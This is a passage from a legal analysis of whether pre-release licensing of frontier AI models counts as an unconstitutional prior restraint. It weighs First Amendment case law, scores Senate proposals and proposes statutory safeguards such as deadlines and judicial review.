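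*Thomas* left open whether prompt court review means a prompt ruling or only a prompt chance to sue. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4* (2004), a case about licensing an adult bookstore in Colorado, the Court required a prompt ruling but held that the state's ordinary court procedures were good enough, as long as judges used their power to speed up cases when necessary. The city's licensing criteria were simple and objective, so a judge could review a refusal quickly. A dispute over whether a model could help someone build a weapon would take much longer, so *Littleton* is weak support for leaving an AI case to the ordinary court calendar.

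| Requirement | Film censorship (*Freedman*) | License for an adult business (*FW/PBS*, *Littleton*) | Content-neutral park permit (*Thomas*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that limit the official's discretion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision within a short fixed time | Yes | Yes | Not under *Freedman*, though Chicago had a limit |
| Government must go to court to refuse | Yes | No, according to O'Connor | No |
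| Government must prove its case in court | Yes | No, according to O'Connor | No |
| Court review | Prompt final decision | Prompt decision, usually through ordinary procedures | Effective review, with no special deadline |

Meeting only the park-permit rules from *Thomas* may not be enough for an AI license, even if courts regard capability tests as content-neutral. In that case, Chicago was managing its own property, where two groups can't use the same field at once. Developers release models on their own servers or websites, and two launches on the same day don't interfere with each other. A cautious drafter would therefore meet at least the adult-business requirements, and all of the *Freedman* requirements if the tests depend on what a model writes.

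### The case for AI approval as a permit system

Mark and Scher place AI approval in this line of cases. They distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as the order against *The Progressive*, from an "administrative" one, in which an agency decides applications under set procedures. They say a classic restraint requires proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, whereas an administrative one can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government must justify each denial. They add that a content-neutral rule on the time, place and manner of speech doesn't need these safeguards. That slightly overstates the exception, because *Thomas* still requires clear standards and effective review for such rules.

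Even if the procedure is sound, a standard that lets officials refuse a model because of what it says must also pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher recognize this and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on material support for terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to teach two such groups about international law and peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a serious but uncertain future harm can be a compelling reason to restrict speech, and they think the risk of biological weapons fits this reasoning better than more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

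*Holder* helps the government on that point. But the ban it upheld covered only support given to, or coordinated with, groups the government had already designated, and the Court stressed that people could still speak and write about those groups independently. A developer that publishes a model's weights offers them to everyone, without coordinating with any particular group. The ban also relied on criminal prosecution and did not require anyone to get a license before speaking.

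Mark and Scher also describe approval regulation in two conflicting ways. Their legal argument requires the government to justify a denial, but their policy proposal requires companies to demonstrate that a model is safe before marketing it. Smith likewise suggests making a deployment license conditional on "demonstrating that a model would behave in a safe manner". A developer that has to prove safety will not get a license if the evidence is inconclusive. Under *Freedman*, the government bears the burden of proof, so a film may be shown if the evidence against it is inconclusive.

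A statute could reduce the conflict with the rule against prior restraint by requiring the developer to hand over the model and its test results, and the agency to persuade a judge that the evidence justifies refusing approval. Supporters of an approval requirement would lose part of what attracts them to it, because the agency would have to allow deployment when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous.

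### Whether films are a good comparison

A new model resembles a new film in that the developer finishes it before launch, plans a release date and can submit it early. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the planned launch, which is close to the early submission Brennan suggested. A licensing agency would also have the same incentive as a film board to refuse.

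Mark and Scher's proposal differs from *Freedman* mainly in what the government has to prove. Maryland's censors could stop a film only if it belonged to a category of expression that the First Amendment does not protect, mainly obscenity. The Supreme Court has never recognized such a category for dangerous technical information, and Mark and Scher accept that instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech. They therefore replace *Freedman*'s requirement that the government prove the film is unprotected with an easier one, that it justify the denial. A court would have to extend *Freedman* to accept that change.

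The Court allowed states to review films as a way to find expression they were already entitled to ban, not because it thought obscenity was an especially serious danger. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that it would be odd if a state could review every film to protect public morals, but Congress could not review a few models a year to prevent mass deaths. But to justify model review on the Court's grounds, Congress would first have to establish which models it may ban outright, and the permit cases don't resolve that question.

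Judicial review would also be harder for a model than for a film. A judge can watch a film in an evening and form an opinion about whether it is obscene. To decide whether a model is dangerous, the judge would have to compare opposing experts' tests, some of which would be classified. The two-day ruling that Brennan admired would be unrealistic. A judge under pressure might defer to the agency, even though *Freedman* required a court's ruling because the Court did not trust the agency to make the final decision.

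Finally, the Court tied its approval of advance review to the medium, stating that "films differ from other forms of expression". It has never upheld a requirement to submit books or newspapers for review before publication. A developer would compare its model to a printing press or a library, and the government would need a reason to treat the model like a film.

### Whether a law can define "unsafe"

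The park cases suggest that a safety standard need not be perfectly precise. One of Chicago's 13 grounds for refusing a permit was an "unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of park users, employees or the public, and the U.S. Supreme Court found the list as a whole reasonably specific and objective. But people agree much less about what makes an AI model dangerous than about what makes an event in a park dangerous.

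If Congress copied the loose definitions in the U.S. Senate's S. 2938 into a licensing law, officials could find grounds to refuse almost any model. The bill directs the Energy Department to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include any "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond the scope its designers intended. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 arguably meets that description. Adverse incidents also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. These definitions do little harm in S. 2938 itself, where they guide testing and not refusals.

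The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is much tighter because it sets minimum levels of casualties or damage, but officials still have to predict whether a model will cause that much harm. A law that set a threshold on a test would leave them less room for judgment. For example, it could define a model as unsafe if novices using it complete a listed set of laboratory steps at least twice as often as novices using only a search engine. If the law also fixed who would run the test and how, officials could not refuse a model because they disliked its politics.

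Even a precise test leaves officials some discretion. In the June dispute, an official could have called Fable unsafe because someone had broken its safeguards, or safe because it added little to what attackers could already do. A law would have to specify whether testers should judge a model with or without its safeguards, and whether they should compare it with models already on the market.

Precise standards also go out of date quickly. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy", and that even leading developers discovered new abilities in their models after release. An agency would so need to revise its tests often. Mark and Scher explain that under ordinary federal procedure, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, and public comment normally takes another 30 to 60. The two steps could take 150 days before the agency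 drafts its final rule, and complex rules may need a comment period of 180 days.

Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, and agencies can sometimes skip public comment on military, foreign-affairs or emergency rules. Either shortcut would make it easier for officials to change a standard with a particular company in mind. As a reasonable compromise, the statute could fix the types of harm and the required level of proof, while the agency updates the technical tests. The agency could apply a new test only to models submitted after it announced the change.

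### Building in protections before courts decide

Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat a model's weights as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that Congress should not wait for an answer, and that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whatever courts decide. Open-weight models are becoming much more popular in the United States. Licensing them would affect many people besides a few large developers, because anyone can run or alter a published model.

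One argument for including safeguards such as deadlines and court review is that wrongly omitting them would do much more harm than including them unnecessarily. If Congress omits them and judges later decide that model weights are speech, a court could strike down the whole system, perhaps just as officials were trying to stop a dangerous model. Congress would then need months to pass a replacement. If Congress includes them and judges decide that weights are not speech, the government will have spent some extra time and money on litigation. Most of the safeguards would be useful even then, since clear standards and quick decisions reduce favoritism in any licensing system.

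The most demanding protection, however, would require the government to go to court whenever it wants to refuse a license. If weights are not speech, Congress would be giving up a stricter system that it could have chosen, in which the developer has to prove safety and doubtful models stay off the market. A legislator who thinks that an open-weight release could kill millions of people might prefer the stricter system and risk losing in court. Vagle's proposal is most persuasive for the less demanding protections, such as written standards, fixed deadlines and access to a judge.

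Another reason to write the protections into the statute is that judges may not supply them. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that officials will work around, override or ignore court rulings on AI that they find unacceptable. If that is even partly right, developers would be better off with a deadline in the statute than hoping a court will later impose one.

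### Scoring three proposals

The table scores S. 2938, the bipartisan Senate draft from September 2026, and the 45-day bill that opponents blocked on the Senate floor late that month. The criteria are the full *Freedman* requirements and the rule from *Lovell* and *Lakewood* against open-ended discretion.

| Safeguard | S. 2938 | Senate draft | 45-day bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds for refusal | Fail: "participate" has no definition | Undecided | Needed if the board may refuse a release |
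| Short fixed wait | Fail | Undecided | Partial: the wait is fixed but fairly long |
| Government must go to court | Fail | Fail: the company has to sue | Needed if the board may refuse a release |
| Government must prove its case | Fail | Undecided | Needed if the board may refuse a release |
| Prompt court decision | Fail | Partial: access to federal court | Needed if the board may refuse or extend the wait |

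S. 2938 scores worst of the three, although it is not the most restrictive. It sets up a testing program but omits the procedures a license would need. Most of its failures matter only if a developer has to wait for the tests to end. In that case, the bill would create an open-ended permit system with none of the *Freedman* safeguards. A two-line amendment defining "participate" and setting a deadline would protect the bill more than any argument about its purpose.

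John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had published no text of the Senate draft when Stan described it in mid-September, and they were still negotiating how much power officials should have. Letting companies challenge a decision in federal court satisfies only part of *Freedman*, because they would have to start the case. O'Connor accepted that arrangement for adult businesses in *FW/PBS*, so courts could still uphold the draft if they applied her approach and Congress added deadlines.

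The 45-day bill is the hardest to assess. Its waiting period ends automatically, which avoids the worst feature of Maryland's law, and a board that can only test models would have no refusal to defend in court. But if releasing a model is protected expression, the wait is still a restraint, and it would apply to every developer whether or not anyone suspected a problem. *Freedman* permits a short delay while officials look for something they may lawfully stop. If the board could not stop anything, the government would need another justification for the 45 days, such as giving hospitals and banks time to fix their software.

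The export-control letter to Anthropic would fail almost every requirement in the table. The Harvard Law Review observes that the letter targeted the models and did not refer to individual outputs. The letter set no deadline for a licensing decision, and Congress has exempted such orders from most ordinary court review.

### When delay amounts to refusal

In *Freedman*, Brennan worried that an exhibitor might win in court only after the best time to show the film had passed. A frontier model also has a limited period before a better one replaces it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and 153 days later, on November 9, announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

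Suppose an agency had refused Fable 5 a license at the end of its review, and Anthropic had sued at once and won. The table adds the review period to the time in court. The 30-day court time is for a ruling under a special fast procedure. The slower times, roughly 120 and 180 days, are the four and six months from the Maryland case.

| Review period | Time in court | Total delay | Share of the 153 days |
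|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 30 days | 51 days | 33% |
| 45 days | 30 days | 75 days | 49% |
| 45 days | 120 days | 165 days | 108% |
| 45 days | 180 days | 225 days | 147% |

With a 45-day review and a four-month wait for the first ruling, Anthropic would not have won the right to release Fable 5 until twelve days after Fable 5.2 came out, when that right would have been worth very little. A company that can foresee this would probably accept the agency's conditions instead of suing, even if it thought them unlawful, so no judge would examine them. The delay would then have the same effect as a refusal. The actual delays in 2026 were much shorter. Fable's users lost access for 19 days, or 12% of the interval, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited preview.

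These figures may overstate the harm. The developer could submit its model while still running its own tests, so part of the review would add no delay. Customers also keep using older models when those are cheaper. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 would have needed its own license, and an agency that had refused Fable 5 might well have refused Fable 5.2 for the same reason, starting the delay again.

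The calculation also suggests a rough limit for legislators. If a developer that wins in court should keep at least half of the 153 days, the agency's review and the court's ruling can together take about 76 days. Each day added to the review leaves the court one day less, so a 45-day review would leave a judge 31 days to rule, and a 21-day review would leave 55.

### Clauses a drafter would need

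A bill that requires approval before release would be much more likely to survive in court if it included the following clauses. The Court has never set exact time limits, so the ones here are suggestions based on the calculation above.

1. The agency may refuse a license only for listed dangers, measured by tests it announced before the developer applied. It may not consider the opinions a model expresses. If publishing a test would help attackers, the agency must still show it to the developer and the judge under seal.
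2. The agency has 21 days to decide. The clock starts when the developer hands over the model and the listed documents, and the agency cannot restart it by asking for more. All testing has to fit within the 21 days, which avoids the problem with the Dallas inspections.
3. If the agency does nothing by the deadline, the developer may release the model. The MONITOR Act has the opposite default.
4. To stop a release for longer, the agency must file a case in federal court before the deadline and prove that the model meets the standard for refusal. The developer has to supply evidence but does not have to prove that the model is safe.
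5. The court must rule within 30 days, using its own judgment on the evidence and with help from independent technical experts. The restraint ends if the court misses the deadline, unless the developer asks for more time.
6. The agency and the court must consider lesser restrictions, such as allowing API access while forbidding publication of the weights.
7. A developer needs a new license only for a change that could plausibly add a listed danger, so that officials do not get a new chance to apply pressure with every routine update.
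8. The agency must publish its decisions and reasons, with secret details removed, so that outsiders can check whether it treats companies alike.

The clause allowing release when the agency misses its deadline would probably meet the most resistance in Congress. If the agency missed the deadline for an open-weight model by a day, the developer could publish the weights and nobody could recall them. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to give 48 hours' notice before publishing, so the agency could ask a judge for a brief emergency order. *Freedman* leaves room for a short restraint that preserves the status quo, but the agency would still need evidence to justify it.

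## Whether releasing a model is protected expression

The Constitution requires *Freedman*'s safeguards only if a license restrains protected expression. Whether the release of a model counts as expression is the fourth premise of the objection, and people who argue about it often run together four separate claims:

1. The weights are speech, so publishing them is speaking.
2. The outputs are the developer's speech.
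3. The outputs are the user's speech.
4. The public has a right to receive the outputs, whoever's speech they are.

A court could accept any one of these and reject the others. None of them depends on an AI having rights. Current law rules that out, as Salib (2024) explains in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, because neither foreigners abroad nor animals have First Amendment rights. The only federal appeals court to consider whether animals have these rights held that a talking cat did not.

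### The weights as speech

Three appeals courts have considered whether computer code is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to post his encryption program online. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expressive as cryptographers use it, and that the license was an unlawful prior restraint because it lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs, because Bernstein's program did not involve any, though Mark and Scher read the panel as denying it protection. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its export rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told the trial court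 to consider what encryption code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it conveyed to readers.

A developer who wants to publish weights would start from *Corley*, where the court considered it irrelevant how few people can read a language. Researchers probe weights, alter them and write papers about what they find, though nobody reads them like a page of text. A digital film can be protected expression even though it is also a file of numbers that means nothing to anyone without a machine.

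Mark and Scher think courts will probably reject the comparison with source code. Engineers do not discuss a model's trillions of parameters one by one. Training produces the parameters, which control what a computer does, so Mark and Scher consider them more like object code. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose elevator shafts and foundations are purely functional. The code for training and running a model is different, because people write it, teach it in graduate courses and argue about it. They suggest that this code might receive weaker protection when a company owns it than when an academic like Bernstein publishes it. Protecting the code would not help a developer much against a release license, because the developer could still publish the code while waiting for approval to release the model.

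The film comparison is also flawed because a film's file stores a particular work that somebody made, whereas weights store no particular message, only the means of producing an unlimited number of them. Most of the weights' expressive value therefore lies in their outputs, and the rest lies in their value to science. A university group that publishes a model's weights alongside a paper, so that others can check its results, is communicating much as Bernstein was. A court could protect that kind of publication without deciding that all weights are speech.

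### The outputs as the developer's speech

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets policies to produce reliable articles, and an AI company chooses training data, writes algorithms and uses human ratings to correct the results so that its answers are reliable. Barthold, writing for the think tank TechFreedom, points to the scandal in early 2024 over Google's Gemini image generator, which produced Asian Vikings and multiethnic Founding Fathers. People blamed Google because they understood that it had shaped the system, which Google then changed.

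The main legal support for this view is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that selecting and ordering other people's posts in a feed is expressive activity. It did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior and don't apply the company's own content standards.

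Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked how far a company could automate content moderation and still be protected by the First Amendment. If people decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she thought, the First Amendment protects their choice even though the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a company that tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model determine which posts are hateful, because perhaps no human has then made an expressive choice. Barrett left these questions open, but Barthold complains that other judges have since treated them as if she had answered them, including in a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision.

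Salib's main objection is that developers aren't trying to say anything in particular. He contrasts a chatbot with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. The game's creator had a message and had to keep the game's outputs consistent with it, whereas the makers of a chatbot want a system that can talk about anything. GPT-4 can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, although probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say on the subject. It will also express opinions that its makers reject, and they don't regard this as a failure. Salib thinks it is a coincidence when its output matches their views.

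Barthold answers with *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade accepted almost anyone who wanted to march, but the Supreme Court held that the parade was their expression and that they could exclude a group. A speaker does not need one clear message to be protected. Barthold adds that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and that no librarian knows every opinion in the library.

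These examples show that a speaker can leave a good deal to chance or to other people, but they don't quite match a chatbot. The parade organizers knew which groups had applied, and Pollock could look at a canvas before he sold it. Nobody at an AI company sees an answer before the user does. Salib considers this difference crucial, because an editor who reads an article and prints it has adopted it as the newspaper's speech. Volokh and colleagues admit that their own claim could prove too much, since companies also influence what they say by hiring, firing and saving money, and the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those decisions. They call the question hard and suggest that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

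Lawfare compares other critics of the claim, who reach Salib's conclusion for different reasons. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that words are speech only if the speaker knows what they are at the time. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models have no intention to communicate. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, Austin and Levy's test would deny protection to the output of every algorithm that relies on gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights during training. Many search engines and social media feeds use such algorithms, so the test would be hard to reconcile with *Moody*.

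*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) argues that judges should decide case by case, using evidence of how much of the training data people wrote, whether outputs can be traced to human sources, and how much human instructions shape the results. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots pass this test. But the first two factors do little to show that the *developer* is speaking, because most of the people who wrote the training data have nothing to do with the company.

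### Whether a written statement of values makes the developer an author

Some developers write down the values they want a model to have, and Volokh and colleagues cite this practice in favor of treating the developer as the author of the model's outputs. When a small group carefully shapes a model to reflect its own views, for instance with a written "constitution", the outputs may convey the group's ideas. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. That document is clearly the company's speech, but it does not follow that Claude's answers are too.

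Barrett's distinction offers a way to judge this. A written rule is good evidence that people made a decision and left the machine to carry it out. If a developer writes that its model should never endorse a political party, the model carries out that decision when it refuses to endorse one. If the developer mainly explains general values and asks the model to use its judgment, the situation is closer to Barrett's doubtful case, in which a company lets a model decide what "hateful" means.

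Salib replies that teaching values to a speaker doesn't make the speaker's words your own. Suppose a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl says she loves Aunt Jennifer. The mother may dislike Aunt Jennifer, and nobody would take the girl's remark as the mother's message. Similarly, a developer could train a model to hold Buddhist values, and it would still talk about the weather and the Beatles. Salib allows that the training itself might be expressive, as when a person rates answers as good or bad, but he treats that as a separate question.

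The comparison with a parent is imperfect because a company sells its chatbot's output under its own name and can retrain the model when customers complain. A court could reasonably attribute more of a chatbot's behavior to the company than it would attribute of a child's behavior to a parent. On balance, a written account of the model's values modestly strengthens the company's claim to authorship. It helps most with answers that apply a specific position from that account, and hardly at all with factual answers such as a description of a rootworm.

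The document could also hurt the developer. A release license would target dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a weapon, which developers' guidelines typically forbid. A company could hardly present those outputs as its message, so it would have to base its case on the harmless answers that the license also holds back. Claiming authorship also makes it harder for a company to disown a harmful answer when somebody sues.

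### The outputs as the user's speech

People use chatbots to draft letters, fill gaps in essays and correct their grammar. Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a camera. Several appeals courts have held that people may record the police in public because the recording lets them say something later, even though they aren't yet saying anything while filming. Mark and Scher think text written with a model remains human speech even if the model distorts what the user meant. But they see a limit to this, because users will have less control over the result as models act more independently.

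Salib thinks this confuses asking with speaking. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, the haiku is Betty's speech. It becomes Amber's only if she likes it and recites it to others. Likewise, a chatbot's slogan becomes the user's speech when the user posts it, and a rule about what the model may generate applies before then. The exception is when a user asks the model to repeat the user's own words. Salib considers this case too unusual to matter much and suggests that safety laws could exempt it.

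The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Salib accepts that a model is a useful tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and that a law restricting such a tool should normally have to pass intermediate scrutiny. Volokh and colleagues want the full protection that courts give to film and the internet. A 1983 case that Barthold cites gives them some support. The Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, even though it found no evidence, apart from the tax itself, that the state wanted to censor anyone.

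Users would still have a weaker case against a release license than Minnesota's newspapers had against the tax. Someone who can't get the newest model can write with an older one, or without AI, and courts applying intermediate scrutiny count such alternatives in the government's favor.

### The right to receive the outputs

Volokh and colleagues think the fourth claim is the strongest. Courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet the First Amendment surely protects people who want to read Aristotle. It also protects people who want to read foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held communist publications from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for them. Corliss Lamont, who was due to receive a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued. The Supreme Court ruled for him based on his rights as the addressee, without deciding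 whether the Chinese publisher had any.

Salib agrees that outputs are very much like speech and that people have a constitutional interest in receiving them, but he considers this interest weak when the speaker has no rights. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but the government refused to let him into the country. The Supreme Court recognized the professors' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which let California prisons stop journalists from interviewing particular inmates face to face. If the same standard applied to AI, preventing a chemical attack would easily justify restricting outputs.

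One objection is that *Mandel* was an immigration case, and courts defer heavily to the government on immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the union leader Harry Bridges defeated the government's attempt to deport him over his alleged communist ties. In Salib's view, Bridges won because, unlike Mandel, he already lived in the United States and therefore had speech rights of his own.

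That comparison isn't very persuasive, because foreigners inside the country generally have more legal protection than those seeking to enter, even in cases that have nothing to do with speech. The Supreme Court has since used *Mandel* as a rule about admitting foreigners, notably in its 2018 decision on President Trump's travel ban. *Lamont* is also a problem for Salib, who reads it as mainly about the government forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The justices described the violation as a limit on the addressee's rights, though they also worried that the card would deter people.

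Mark and Scher also object that hearing something does not make it speech. If a tree falls in a forest and someone hears it, the crash is still only a noise. Barthold argues nearly the opposite, that the power of a text lies in its effect on the reader and its origin is irrelevant. For chatbots, Barthold has the stronger argument. Unlike a falling tree, a chatbot is built to produce sentences that people understand, and readers can get facts and arguments from those sentences as they can from a book. The tree is a better comparison for a model whose output nobody reads.

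### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was one of the first courts to face these questions, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, the company that ran the chatbot, and it asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

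In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of Character AI's chatbots is speech. The company had compared its chatbots to other media that courts protect. According to Courthouse News, Conway replied that it had not explained how they were similar, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The same report describes her as ruling that the models are not speech, which is stronger than what she wrote. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the qualifier "at this stage", which left room for the company to try again later.

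The company did better on the fourth claim. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway accepted that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that the company could assert this right for them. That is hard to reconcile with her doubt that there was any speech to receive. Goldman was also puzzled by the company's role, since it was not a listener and apparently did not claim to be the publisher.

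Conway also treated the app as a product, which means its maker can be liable if a defect causes harm. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she did so only for claims about defects in the app's design, not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Barthold objects to treating a chatbot as a product, arguing that a book is a product too and a disturbing message doesn't make it defective. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the case, told the Columbia Journalism Review that words and speech are different and that only speech deserves protection.

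*Garcia* is weak authority for either side. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, criticizes the First Amendment analysis as "cursory" and notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case later settled, as Barthold reports, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The suit also sought damages for harm that had already happened. A developer challenging a license requirement would have a stronger claim to protection, because the government would be blocking every conversation with the model before anyone had complained about one.

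### Three kinds of release

The strength of the four claims depends on what the developer is releasing.

| Claim | Chatbot offered through an API | Open-weight model | Model that only operates software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are speech | Irrelevant, since the developer keeps the weights | Doubtful, but plausible for research | Arises only if the developer publishes the weights |
| The outputs are the developer's speech | Plausible for answers that follow the developer's stated positions | Weaker, because others can retrain the model | Very weak |
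| The outputs are the user's speech | Moderate: the model is a tool for writing | Stronger, because users can shape the model themselves | Weak, unless the model publishes something for the user |
| The public may receive the outputs | Strong | Strong | Very weak if nobody reads them |

Publishing a model's weights shifts control over its output from the developer to the user. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it until its output contradicts the developer's views, and the developer can then hardly claim that output as its own message. This control also strengthens the user's claim to the output as their own expression. A novelist who trains a published model on her own books and keeps adjusting it until it writes as she wants has made far more choices than someone who types a question into a chatbot.

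The third kind of model might adjust the valves at a water plant by sending commands to the plant's computers, without a chat window. Nobody expresses or learns anything through those commands, just as nobody does through a thermostat or automated share-trading software. Requiring a license to release such a model would raise few First Amendment problems unless the developer wanted to publish the weights.

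However, an agent that operates software can also publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical in which the inventor Stephen Thaler tells his Creativity Machine to "take down" politicians who favor regulating AI. Thaler supplies only the goal, and the machine chooses the targets, writes thousands of attack messages and posts them. Barthold accepts that an agent could someday be so far removed from human input that nobody's right of editorial control is involved. He would still protect people who want to read what it writes, including conversations on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents.

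These distinctions would be of limited help to the government because frontier models are general-purpose. The same weights can answer questions in a chat window and operate a computer, and the licensing bills cover the model itself rather than a particular use. A developer refused a license could therefore always point to the conversations it wanted to offer. Congress could instead write a narrower license that lets a model talk to people while its developer waits for permission to let it act on other computers. Such a license would be easier to defend against all four claims, but it would not stop a model from telling a person how to make a pathogen.

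### Which claims would bring a license under the prior-restraint rule

Suppose a court accepts only one of the four claims, and also finds that the license regulates expression and not merely conduct.

The second claim would help developers most. If a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, a license to release the chatbot is a permit to speak. It would not matter that the answers don't exist yet, because the order against Jay Near also covered newspapers he had not yet written.

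Under the first claim, the rule would apply to open-weight releases, because the developer would need permission to publish. The claim would not help a developer that offers its model only through an API.

The third claim probably would not trigger the full rule against prior restraint by itself. Users would lose a tool for writing and publishing, but they would not need a license to write or publish anything. Under *Lakewood*, a license so closely tied to expression would still need clear limits on officials' discretion, and it would probably have to pass intermediate scrutiny. Developers would object that England's licensing of printing presses also controlled a tool. If a court found a model similar enough to a press, the third claim could trigger the full rule.

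The fourth claim is the hardest to assess, but it is important because courts are more likely to accept it than the others. *Freedman* suggests that it could be enough. The Supreme Court protected Ronald Freedman even though he had not made the French film he showed and, on Salib's account, its makers had no First Amendment rights if they were abroad. A developer could argue that it likewise wants to distribute words it did not write to people entitled to receive them.

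Salib could answer that Freedman chose the film and so adopted it as his own speech, while a developer has not seen the answers its model will give. But the Court has also protected distributors who don't know what they are distributing. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold cites, it overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. A bookseller liable for books he hadn't read would stock fewer of them, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. The comparison is imperfect because every book in the shop had a human author. Still, a court that follows *Lamont* and *Smith* could apply the prior-restraint rule to a chatbot's release without deciding who is speaking.

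A court that followed Salib's reading of *Mandel* would uphold the licensing requirement if the government had a genuine safety reason for it. In Salib's example, a safety law forbids the release of GPT-6 until OpenAI does more safety work, because the model has produced the formula for a new chemical weapon. The same law need not stop OpenAI from posting that formula on its website, because the company would then have adopted it as its own speech. Salib thinks a separate rule against posting the most dangerous outputs might also survive in court.

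## Whether safety tests regulate conduct or content

Even if a court agrees that releasing a model is expression, the government can try to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that its license regulates what the model can do rather than the content of its output. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what officials test before granting the license.

### The cases on conduct

In March 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to persuade others of his antiwar views. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law against destroying draft cards applied equally to someone who burned one in private with no message. The Court set out a test for laws that regulate conduct but also incidentally restrict expression. Such a law is valid if it is within the government's powers, furthers an important interest unrelated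 to suppressing expression, and restricts expression no more than that interest requires. The government can cite the case to argue that a model that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whatever its developer meant to express by releasing it.

The Court went further in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). A sheriff's deputy had seen customers having sex and soliciting prostitution in an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York, and the district attorney sued to close the building for a year under a public health law. The Court held that the First Amendment did not apply because the sexual activity expressed nothing. It also rejected a comparison with *Near*, since the owners could sell the same books elsewhere and nobody had judged any book in advance.

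Even under *Arcara*, the Court would scrutinize a penalty if expressive conduct led to it, or if the law inevitably singled out people engaged in expression. Justice O'Connor added in her concurrence that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop that sold indecent books. The ruling helps the government most with conditions unrelated to a model's output, such as locks on server rooms. It helps less with a refusal to let a developer release a model, because the developer, unlike the bookseller in *Arcara*, can't avoid the restriction by moving to another address.

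*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also favors the government. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market, where about 170 million people used it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress had a good reason unrelated to the app's content, which was to stop China from collecting Americans' data, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. The government also feared that China would secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not decide whether that fear alone would have justified the law. A license for AI models would therefore be safest from a First Amendment challenge if it were based on a danger unrelated to ideas.

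### The cases on content

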